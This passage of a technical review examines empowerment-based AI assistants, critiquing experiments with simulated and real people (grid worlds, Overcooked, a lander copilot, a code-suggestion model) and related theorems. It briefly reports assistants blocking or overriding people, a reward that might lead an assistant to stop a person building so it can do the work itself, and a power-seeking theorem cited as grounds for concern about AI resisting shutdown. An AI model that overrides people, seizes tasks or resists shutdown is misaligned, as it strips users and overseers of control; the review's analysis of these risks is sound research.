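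With a horizon of 1, opening the door does help once the leader is standing at it, because the leader then has 5 cells within reach instead of 4. But if the assistant needs three steps to get to the switch and its discount factor is 0.1, the extra cell counts for only 0.001. A high discount factor would give more weight to this gain, but also to what happens afterwards. If the leader's goal is a corner of the second room, it will have only 3 cells within reach for the rest of the run after it gets there. Waiting at the shut door scores 4, so the assistant again has a reason to keep the leader from its goal.

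Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method in their own two grids. The resulting assistant opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5, and kept clear of the corridor only with horizons of 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids, so a designer who had tested only the door might well have chosen 4, which fails in the corridor grid.

Longer horizons surprisingly failed, even though they solve the problem in the simplified corridor. Random rollouts may be the reason. In that corridor, a leader at the goal can reach either far corner of the room in seven steps, but a random rollout with five possible actions ends in a given one of those corners only about once in 26,000 tries. Because random rollouts so rarely make good use of the extra steps, the dead end keeps a low score even when the horizon is long enough to include the way out.

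### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A designer can catch several of these failures before training by calculating the estimate for a few situations where the right behaviour is obvious, such as an open door and a shut one. The calculation should cover the person's whole route to a plausible goal, because the corridor looks harmless if the calculation stops at its entrance.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
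|---|---|---|
| The assistant overrides the person and keeps them from finishing, as when the lander hovers | Weight too high | Lower the weight, or reward changes in the estimate |
| The assistant behaves as if there were no bonus | Weight too low, perhaps after a change of units | Compare the total bonus over a run with the task reward |
| A door stays shut although opening it costs nothing | Horizon too short to reach past the door | Lengthen the horizon until opening the door changes the estimate |
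| The assistant blocks a narrow route that the person keeps trying to enter | Short horizon with a high discount factor | Lengthen the horizon; if that costs too much computation, lower the discount factor |
| The assistant never starts a job that takes several steps | Discount factor too low | Raise the discount factor, then check the weight again |
| All positions score about the same | Horizon too long for the size of the space | Shorten the horizon |
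| Longer horizons make rollout estimates worse | Random rollouts rarely reach distant states | Use more rollouts, or simulate more purposeful movement |

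## Results with simulated partners

Researchers have mostly tested empowering assistants on simulated people, because a program can play thousands of games and its designers know its exact goal. They check whether increasing the simulated person's estimated empowerment also helps that person reach a goal the assistant doesn't know. In several tests, they also compare increasing empowerment with inferring the person's goal or reward.

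### Freeing a trapped person

In Du and colleagues' grid, the simulated person heads straight for a goal cell but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block into any free neighbouring cell. In one starting position, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four surround the person in the centre. Each method had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

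Du and colleagues gave goal inference either two candidate goals or every cell in the grid. They also tested an "oracle", an assistant that knows the goal. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials:

| Assistant | From the corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
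| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

With a short and correct list of candidate goals, goal inference always worked and was faster than empowerment. With a wrong or very long list, it failed in about half of the trials from the centre, while empowerment never failed. With only 100 trials, the difference between goal inference's success rates of 50% and 55% could easily be chance, but the difference between either rate and empowerment's 100% could not.

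Where goal inference often failed, the step counts make it look better than it was, because they exclude failed trials. Its average of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials that it solved, which may have been the easier ones.

Whether the speed of goal inference is worth the risk depends on how often the true goal is on the assistant's list and how long a failure lasts. Suppose the list has two candidates, the person starts in the centre, and each failure lasts the full 1,000 steps. Goal inference then takes fewer steps on average only if the true goal is on the list at least 99.5% of the time. If someone else can rescue the person after 20 steps, the true goal needs to be on the list only 73% of the time.

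Compared with the oracle, the empowerment assistant lost more time when the person was in the centre than when they were in the corner. This is probably because a person in the corner can head towards most goals through either exit, while a person in the centre needs an exit that faces the goal, and only one or two do. Counting options alone gives the assistant no basis for opening those exits first.

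Du and colleagues highlighted these two positions because a trapped person needs help most. The positions also favour the empowerment method, since freeing someone helps with almost any goal. The grid didn't test what the assistant does when it must take away one of the person's options to provide another.

### How goal inference got stuck

In every failure of goal inference, the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block onto the true goal cell. The person walked up to the block and waited. Since the person made no more moves, the assistant learned nothing new and left the block there until time ran out.

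This was fairly likely because the grid was small. From the centre, even the person helped by the oracle needed only about two steps on average, so a block moved by one cell could easily land on the goal. The centre also had twice as many blocks to misplace as the corner, which may be why goal inference failed more often there.

A better human action model could prevent some of these failures by treating waiting as evidence about where the goal is. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% probability that the goal is under the block. It expects a person to wait 95% of the time if the goal is there and 5% of the time if the goal is somewhere they can reach. The probability rises to 68% after one step of waiting and 98% after two. The assistant would then move the block. This works when every cell is on the assistant's list of possible goals, but not when the true goal is missing from it.

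An assistant that maximises empowerment avoids the deadlock without any such reasoning. A block next to the person reduces the number of places they can go, so the assistant has a reason to move it. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment when the deadlock occurs would make the failed trials succeed. A combined assistant could infer the goal while the person is making progress and switch to empowerment when progress stops, but Du and colleagues left this to future work.

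Du and colleagues attribute the variance proxy's one failure, in a corner trial, to the assistant blocking the goal.

### Grids with more obstacles

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested its contrastive method, ESR, in a modified version of this grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 obstacles. It compared ESR with four other assistants:

- AvE, the method of Du and colleagues
- the goal inference method from the same earlier study, which has the advantage of a model of the environment
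- reward inference, which learns how valuable each action seems to be to the person, works out a reward from those values and trains the assistant to increase it
- an assistant that acts at random

With two obstacles, ESR and AvE ended up earning about the same reward, but AvE learned faster. With five or more, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also did poorly in all but the easiest grid. The curves are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to explain the result.

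AvE did worse than chance, which is surprising because in the original grid even its variance proxy, which takes less compute, freed a person surrounded by four blocks every time. Perhaps random rollouts hardly get anywhere in a crowded grid, so moving one block barely changes the estimate. With such a weak signal, an assistant might repeat useless actions, while a random assistant keeps moving blocks and eventually opens a path.

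Differences between the two versions of the grid or in how the researchers set up AvE could also have contributed. The team that developed ESR ran the comparison, and teams often have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. But this team knew AvE well, because Anca Dragan is an author of both papers. An independent test in the crowded grids would show how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

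### Cooking with a partner

The same paper also tested ESR in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play. It picked up ingredients and cooked them, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The assistant received the state of the kitchen as an image, which made this a harder test for the estimator.

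The scores in three kitchen layouts were:

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random partner | ESR's gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 | 32% |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 | 21% |

ESR had the highest score in every layout. In the cramped room it scored nearly 18 times as high as AvE, mostly because AvE was so harmful there. A partner that pressed buttons at random scored more than 13 times as high as AvE. Reward inference also scored well below the random partner in the cramped room and roughly matched it in the other two layouts.

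The random partner is therefore the more useful comparison, and ESR's scores were 21% to 40% higher than its scores. The gain is most certain in the cramped room, where it is more than five times ESR's margin of error, and least certain in asymmetric advantages, where it is a little over twice the margin. These ratios treat the random partner's scores as exact because the paper gives no margins of error for them. Its appendix lists 15 seeds for the cramped room and five for the coordination ring, but gives no number for asymmetric advantages.

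Two other comparisons would have made the scores easier to interpret. A partner that stands still out of the way would have shown whether the random partner was helping or hindering. A partner trained on the game's actual score would have shown how much room for improvement remains, for example whether 8.4 points in the coordination ring is close to the best possible result.

In the coordination ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the person put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and an assistant designed to finish a dish as soon as possible might have filled that one first. ESR made the person's choice of pot matter more by following it. The overall score was still higher than with a random partner, but the example shows how an assistant can increase someone's influence without taking the quickest route to their goal.

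### Foraging and Tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their choice measures with a stricter baseline, an assistant they trained explicitly to help the simulated leader succeed. This supervised assistant had information about the leader's goal that the choice-based assistants never received. If the choice-based assistants do as well as the supervised one, not knowing the goal has barely reduced their performance.

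Besides the small grids with the door and the dead end, the method was tested in the foraging game and in Tag. The assistants performed about as well as assistants explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. However, the reward in both games came from the leader's action probabilities, which a real person can't supply.

One plausible reason an assistant could do better without the goal is that the supervised assistant's reward arrives only occasionally, for instance when a pursuer catches the leader. Immediate choice gives the assistant a score at every step, so it can learn that the leader is in trouble before the leader gets caught. A denser reward is easier to learn from, even if it is slightly less accurate. This advantage would be in training, so a supervised assistant with more training or a better-designed reward might catch up.

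### Goal inference at a larger scale

*AssistanceZero* has since weakened one argument for empowerment, which is that a person's goal is hard to infer when there are many possible goals. Its simulated person builds a house in a world based on the game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

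Because the assistant can't keep a separate probability for each of these goals, it uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location, based on everything that has happened so far. The assistant also predicts the person's next action. It uses both predictions to simulate the results of different moves and choose the best one. The researchers train the assistant on one set of houses and test it on different ones.

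A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at the same task. The assistant gains a point for each correct change to the building and loses one for each mistake. Early in training, most of its changes are mistakes, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own changes helped slightly. According to the paper, however, this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might try to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

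The main comparison paired several assistants with a simulated person that combined imitation of real players with planning, over 1,000 games:

| Assistant | Plan completed | Person's building actions | Part of the plan built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predicts the person's next actions, like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
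| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the person about 27% of their building actions, and the other two assistants saved at most 2%. The difference in how much of the plan was completed is too small to be conclusive, because the margin of error for AssistanceZero is 2.4 percentage points.

Real people also built with AssistanceZero, and they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

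The person couldn't make corrections of this kind in Du and colleagues' grid, because the blocks were too heavy for them to move. When a person undoes the assistant's mistake, they also show it what the mistake was. The deadlock may therefore be a problem mainly where people can't reverse what the assistant does.

The success of goal inference in *AssistanceZero* may not extend to every long list of goals, because houses have a lot in common. Walls continue and roofs are usually symmetrical, so the assistant can predict much of a house from a few blocks. Unlike an empowerment estimate, its goal inference also needed a collection of example houses, which amounts to knowing what sort of thing people want to build. A goal unlike any of the examples could still mislead it.

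### How realistic the simulated people were

Some of the simulated people in these studies are much more realistic than others. The person in Du and colleagues' grid always moves towards the goal and waits when the way is blocked. A real person would probably step back, point at the block or try another route. Any of these would give a goal-inferring assistant more information, so the simulation may exaggerate how often goal inference fails.

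*AssistanceZero* measured how its simulated people differed from real ones. Real participants completed 80% of a house in ten minutes. A simulated person trained by PPO to maximise reward completed 99%, and one that only imitated recorded play completed 41%. One that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and predicted real actions far better than the reward maximiser did. Building the imitation models took only 18 recorded games by five people.

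The imitation model fell behind because small errors accumulated. The simulated cook in Overcooked was also trained by imitation, so it may have had a similar weakness. If so, part of ESR's advantage could come from making up for mistakes that real players wouldn't make. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists the lack of tests with real people among its limitations.

### When knowing the goal matters

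Different methods do best in different experiments partly because the experiments require different kinds of help. In the block grid, the person needs a way out to reach almost any goal. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved the person only 1.1 steps from the corner and 2.9 from the centre. Protecting a leader from pursuers is similar, since being caught is bad whatever the leader wants to do next.

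When helping to build a house, by contrast, the assistant can dig a foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but it can't place a window without some idea of where the person wants it. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment might fetch materials or clear the ground, but it would have little reason to put up one wall rather than another, because a wrong wall takes away as much free space as a right one. Empowerment therefore seems better suited to removing obstacles than to sharing work whose value depends on the plan.

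This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because these experiments did not compare the strongest methods on each side with each other. They compared ESR with a goal inference method from 2020 and a general method for inferring rewards, and AssistanceZero with PPO and two forms of imitation. A fair comparison would need the same simulated person in both kinds of task, with goals that range from familiar to entirely new.

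Disempower-Grid, a newer set of test grids from Yang and colleagues, could provide part of this. Its main purpose is to measure effects on bystanders, but it includes training code for both empowerment and goal inference in the same environments. Its assistants help with movement through a grid, so researchers would still need to add a task like building, where useful help depends on the details of the goal.

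## Results with people

Only two published studies seem to have tested an empowering assistant on real people. In one, 20 people played the lander game with a copilot, and in the other, 18 programmers tried a tool that suggests code. Before each study, the researchers tested their method on simulated people.

### The lander game with simulated pilots

The shared-control set-up that Du and colleagues used comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The player has at most 20 seconds to land between two flags, which the copilot can't see and whose position changes from game to game. The copilot overrides a command only if it expects the command to turn out much worse than the best action. If it scores the best action 10 and the worst 0, then under the setting that Reddy and colleagues chose for human players, it accepts any command that scores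 at least 4. It replaces any other command with the closest acceptable action.

In that earlier study, all 12 participants landed more often and crashed less with the copilot than alone. Four people who flew a real quadrotor also did better with a copilot. Du and colleagues asked whether adding their variance bonus to the reward would make such a copilot more helpful.

They first tried it with four simulated pilots. Each was a handicapped version of a program that could see the flags and landed successfully 58.2% of the time by itself. The table shows how often each pilot landed with the copilot that suited it best, averaged over ten random seeds:

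| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Lags (repeats its last action 85% of the time) | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Errs (takes a wrong action 30% of the time) | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Uses only the side thrusters | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus made the biggest difference for the pilot that errs, which landed less often with the ordinary copilot than it did alone. The bonus made almost no difference for the pilot that lags.

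The pilot that does nothing gives the copilot no clue about where the flags are and makes no use of its control. If its improvement from 5.9% to 9.7% is real, it must come from the copilot's own flying. Some of the bonus's benefit to the other pilots may also come from steadier flying rather than from their commands having more effect.

### Twenty players

The participants practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot. Half the group started with one copilot and half with the other, and nobody knew how the two differed. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. If the bonus made no difference, a gap this large would arise in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies (p < 0.0001).

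The study had no condition in which people played alone, so it shows that the bonus improved the copilot but not whether either copilot was better than none. The 2018 study suggests that a copilot of this type usually helps. But the ordinary copilot made one simulated pilot perform worse and may have done the same to some people.

It is also unclear how much the copilots adapted to each player. They were pretrained for 500 games with the lagging pilot, the only one that the bonus hadn't helped, but each participant played only 50 games with each copilot. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues doubted that the copilots could learn anything in so few games. Comparing them with copilots that stopped learning after pretraining would have tested this. If all participants started with the same two pretrained copilots, the p-value also accounts only for differences between players and not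 for luck in training, so one copilot may have done better because its training happened to go well.

### Whether the players felt in control

After playing, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each copilot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
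| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot helped too little | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| The copilot got better over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

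With seven questions, there is a fair chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by seven. After this correction, only the difference for the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier remained significant.

This result is awkward for a method promoted mainly as a way to give people more control, but it doesn't show that felt control stayed the same. The rating for control rose by 1.1 points, more than any other rating, and the Bonferroni correction is strict when questions overlap as much as these do. A larger study might well confirm the increase. Even with the bonus, though, the rating for control was only a little above the neutral 4, and players still tended to agree that the copilot often overrode useful commands.

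Participants also said which copilot they preferred and which they had been more successful with. The most common answer was 7, strongly in favour of the bonus, but the average was 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2, so a sizeable minority must have disagreed. With 20 participants, the average was only about two standard errors above neutral.

The players' comments help explain the mixed ratings. The copilot with the bonus kept the lander slower and steadier, but it gave players less control over the side thrusters and so over the lander's next move. The landings suggest that players still gained control over where the lander ended up.

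Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, found a similar trade-off when they reanalysed the lander games from 2018, in which the copilot had no empowerment bonus. They estimated the mutual information between the player's command and the change in the lander's state. Over one step, the mutual information was lower when players did better, because the copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many commands. Between the command and the state at the end of the game, it was higher when players did better. A copilot can therefore reduce a player's immediate influence while increasing their eventual influence. However, the researchers switched to the longer interval only after the shorter one gave an unexpected result, which makes the second finding more tentative.

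### Learning what a person's commands mean

*First Contact* also describes the closest thing to a third human study of empowerment. The paper criticises the aim of maximising control because many interfaces give people equal control, and most of them are hard to use. For example, scrambling a keyboard's keys leaves every letter available but makes typing difficult.

The paper's solution is to add a second quantity, the mutual information between the current state and the person's command. The total simplifies to:

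$$I(S; A^H) + I(A^H; S' \mid S) = H(A^H) - H(A^H \mid S, S')$$

Here *A^H* is the command, *S* is the current state and *S′* is the next one. The term *H*(*A^H* | *S*), which raises effective empowerment when a person is indecisive, cancels out. Someone who always goes north at one junction and always east at another now gets a high score, although their effective empowerment is zero at both.

If the state fully determines the person's command, the total score is just as high when the interface ignores the command. The method therefore relies on people becoming erratic when an interface doesn't respond properly, which is plausible but won't always happen.

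Twelve people tested the method by moving a cursor to targets with a mouse. The interface rotated the mouse's directions by a random angle. It tried up to 30 angles for ten rounds each and searched for the one with the highest score, without knowing the targets. In under half an hour, it found settings that brought people much closer to their targets than random angles did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which people find fairly easy to reverse in their heads. Across people and interfaces, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance.

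Capacity would have been useless here because every angle lets the person move the cursor in every direction. The experiment therefore supports measuring what people actually do, at least for a task where the interface has to learn only one number. In a harder test, the first author learned to fly the lander with hand gestures, and usually avoided crashing but only occasionally landed successfully.

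### Code suggestions for a simulated programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Empower learns to write predictable code and then stop. A language model simulated the programmer for up to 50 rounds and wrote up to ten tokens of its own in each.

The main measure was the pass rate, the share of programs that passed every test. A second measure, the discounted pass rate, also accounts for effort. A program that fails scores zero, and one that passes scores

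$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

where the tokens read are the assistant's suggestions and the tokens written are the programmer's own. A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 300 scores 0.83. The weights reflect the assumption that writing a token takes five times as much effort as checking one.

The rivals included the same assistant models without training, with and without a ten-token limit, and versions trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The pass rates were:

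| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained to write 20 tokens | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

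Empower had the highest pass rate and discounted pass rate in all six pairings. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only one pairing shows a gain that large, from 9.7% to 28.2%. Across all six, the average improvement over the assistant trained to write 20 tokens is about 107%.

That baseline was also weak, since its training made all three assistants worse when Llama played the programmer. Empower improves on the best rival in each row by 10% to 151%, and the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

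The simulation also favoured cautious assistants. The simulated programmer, unlike a real one, couldn't change code once it was in the program, so any mistake in an accepted suggestion was permanent. The results include no simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show whether Empower helped or only did less harm than the other assistants. The programmer models might have done better without suggestions, since they were larger than the assistants.

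### Eighteen programmers

Each participant worked on one problem, which was to simulate either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent up to 25 minutes on it alone, then up to 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without extra training and with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

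| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Participants who thought they deleted less of its work | 17 | 1 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

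The paper's abstract reports the 14 participants who preferred Empower as 78%. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether Empower is better. A two-sided test gives 0.031, so the preference is still significant but less certain. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

The reported p-value for the higher acceptance rate is 0.0002, which is roughly what a test gives if it treats the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. But the suggestions were shown to only 18 people, some of whom probably accept suggestions more readily than others, so the true uncertainty is greater.

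Length may explain much of the result. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, and a shorter suggestion has less room for mistakes and takes less time to read. In the simulation with Llama as the programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had higher acceptance rates than Empower, although they led to fewer correct programs.

Accounting for suggestion length changes the comparison of deletions. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. These percentages are rough because accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average. Comparing Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short would have shown whether it matters where a suggestion stops.

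The paper reports no solve rates for the human participants, so it is unknown whether the version they preferred also helped them write correct programs. The simulated results don't settle this because people used the version of Empower with a threshold of 4 bits instead of 0.32. The participants had already worked on the problem alone, so they may have been less willing to read long suggestions than someone starting from scratch.

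Gains with simulated people don't always carry over to real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested writing assistants on 283 people. An assistant trained with one simulated user beat the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, but an assistant trained with a different simulated user won only 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

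### What a preference leaves out

People may also like an assistant that reduces their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The programmers' preference for Empower is therefore weak evidence that it empowered them, though it is good evidence that they found it pleasant to use.

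In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model. The participants' confidence in their own ability generally fell while their trust in the model rose. Empower might avoid this by leaving more decisions to the writer, but its study didn't include questions about confidence.

Such effects may also take longer to appear than either study allowed. Participants spent at most about 17 minutes playing with each copilot and 15 minutes coding with each assistant. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glaw, 2026) reviews research on how much control people feel they have when working with robots, and recommends standard questionnaires and longer studies in everyday settings.

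### Other ways to help people

Other copilots help people without knowing their goal or measuring their empowerment. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) tested one copilot on two tasks, landing the craft and flying it to a random point in the air, without telling the copilot which task the player had. All participants in the landing task rated this copilot above a placebo, and it compared favourably with the 2018 copilot. Du and colleagues compared their copilot only with one that lacked the empowerment bonus, so their study doesn't show that empowerment stabilises flight better than the 2020 method or a simple penalty for speed and tilt.

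Researchers have also tested goal inference with people. *Assistron* (2026) infers what someone wants a robot arm to do from spoken instructions and joystick movements. It halved the time people spent actively controlling the arm compared with using a joystick alone, and people who were worse with the joystick saved more time. Sometimes it inferred the wrong goal, and the user had to take over.

In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), 12 people controlled a cursor with an assistant that adjusted its help according to how sure it was of their goal. The study reports benefits for effort, satisfaction and the feeling of control. This may be partly because the screen showed which goal the assistant had inferred and how much it was helping. The lander players had no such display. Showing them when the copilot overrode a command might have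 made them feel more in control without any change to the copilot.

Kille (2026) notes in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* that people usually move most consistently at the points that matter most to a task, such as a narrow doorway, and more freely elsewhere. An assistant that takes over predictable movements because it treats them as unimportant would therefore take over at exactly those points. Kille designed an assistant that preserves people's pattern of movement, and a study of people pushing a powered wheelchair suggests that it can support both performance and autonomy.

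No study seems to have directly compared an empowering assistant with a modern goal-inferring one, either with people or with simulated partners. The lander game would suit such a test because its flags give every player a clear goal, and researchers could make that goal easier or harder to infer by changing the number of possible landing sites.

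## When more influence serves the person's goals

Experiments cannot cover every goal a person might have, so the case for empowerment also relies on two theoretical arguments that more influence helps whatever the goal. One starts from the observation that keeping options open is useful for most goals. The other is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links effective empowerment to the reward a person earns.

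### Options as a means to most goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as staying alive or gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of it. They define the power of a state as the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible rewards, leaving out the reward for already being there:

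$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function and *V\** is the total discounted reward that the best policy for *R* earns. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can pick a room and stay there, then as γ approaches 1, power approaches 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

A person stands at a fork where the left hallway leads to room A, and an equally long right hallway leads to a choice between rooms B and C. The person stays in whichever room they enter. If the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, going right is best in four of the six possible orders. Turner and colleagues generalise this count by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. They say one action is better than another "for most reward functions" if,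 whichever function they start from, it is better in at least as many reassignments as it is worse.

The result holds under three conditions. First, the futures available after turning right include a copy of those available after turning left, so that swapping pairs of states (the two hallways, and rooms A and B) turns each left-hand future into a right-hand one. Second, the person can reach the states on either side only by choosing at the fork. Third, the person acts optimally in a finite environment whose state they can see.

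The first condition is hard to meet. If the right hallway is one step longer and the discount factor is 0.5, the delay halves the value of B and C, and going left is best in four of the six orders. Delays don't matter to an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, so a second theorem for such agents compares only the places where they can end up.

More power doesn't always mean a better choice. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north gives access to three final states and going north-east to only two. North has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. In this example, an assistant that steered people towards the most options would usually send them on a worse route.

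Turner and colleagues present their result as a reason to worry about AI systems that resist being shut down. Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that if most goals make options worth having, an assistant that provides options will probably be useful to someone whose goal it doesn't know. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for any particular goal. But they state the condition too loosely, as one set of futures containing more states than the other. A long one-way passage to a single room contains more states than a short passage to two rooms, yet it leads to only one place to stay.

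An assistant can often add an option without removing another, such as by opening one door without closing any others. A person who acts optimally can ignore the new option, so they can't be worse off under any goal, and the theorem isn't needed. It matters when the assistant must give up some options to provide others, like the robot that can hold only one door open. In that case, the theorem supports a claim about the average over goals, treating every reassignment of rewards as equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely than others in practice.

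Their measure of power also differs from empowerment. Suppose that in one town, the café a person picks for lunch determines which of two cinemas they can reach afterwards, while in another town they can pick either café and then either cinema. In both towns, empowerment is 1 bit at lunchtime and 1 bit in the evening, because it is calculated for one moment at a time. But the second town allows four combinations of café and cinema, and the first only two. Turner and colleagues use a similar case to argue that average optimal value is the better measure of control.

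### A lower bound on reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* connects effective empowerment to reward directly. Its Theorem 3.1 is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where 𝓔 is the discounted total of effective empowerment in nats, *e* is about 2.718, and *J* is the person's expected reward, averaged over possible goals and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that:

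- the possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states
- the person is noisily rational, with reliability β
- some pair of policies gives every state a positive probability of being visited
- γ is "sufficiently large", so the horizon is long.

If the theorem is true, *J* is at least (*e*/β)√𝓔. With β = 3, raising effective empowerment from 0.3 to 0.6 nats would raise this minimum from 0.50 to 0.70, but the person's reward could still fall from 0.9 to 0.75 without violating the bound. The blog post *empowerment assistance* (2025) asks whether the result is too good to be true, and whether an empowering agent is guaranteed to optimise the person's reward. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that, even on average. The bound also weakens as people become more reliable. With β = 30, the same increase in empowerment would raise the minimum only from 0.05 to 0.07.

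### Checking the proof

The reward assumption contains a slip. As printed, it sets each state's reward to (1 − γ)*X* − 1/|*S*|, where the values of *X* are shares that add up to 1 and |*S*| is the number of states. With ten states and γ = 0.99, the second term lowers the long-run total by 10, but the proof requires totals between 0 and 1. Removing that term fixes this.

A simple case tests the remaining steps. A person with β = 1 stands in a hall with ten doors, each leading to a different room. They can wait in the hall as long as they like, but they can't leave a room once they enter it. All the stated assumptions hold.

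Lemma B.1 states that over a long horizon, an action carries no more information about the future state than about the person's reward function. The argument is that the person's position eventually settles into a long-run pattern that depends only on their policy, and so on their reward, not on where they started or what they did first. An early action can then predict the distant future only by revealing the reward.

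This doesn't follow from the assumption that every state is reachable under some policies. In the hall, the person's choice of door determines where they will be forever. Their actions carry log 10 = 2.30 nats of information about the final room, but a single action carries only about 0.003 nats about their reward, because with β = 1 they choose almost at random. The lemma needs the stronger condition that the person can always get from any state to any other.

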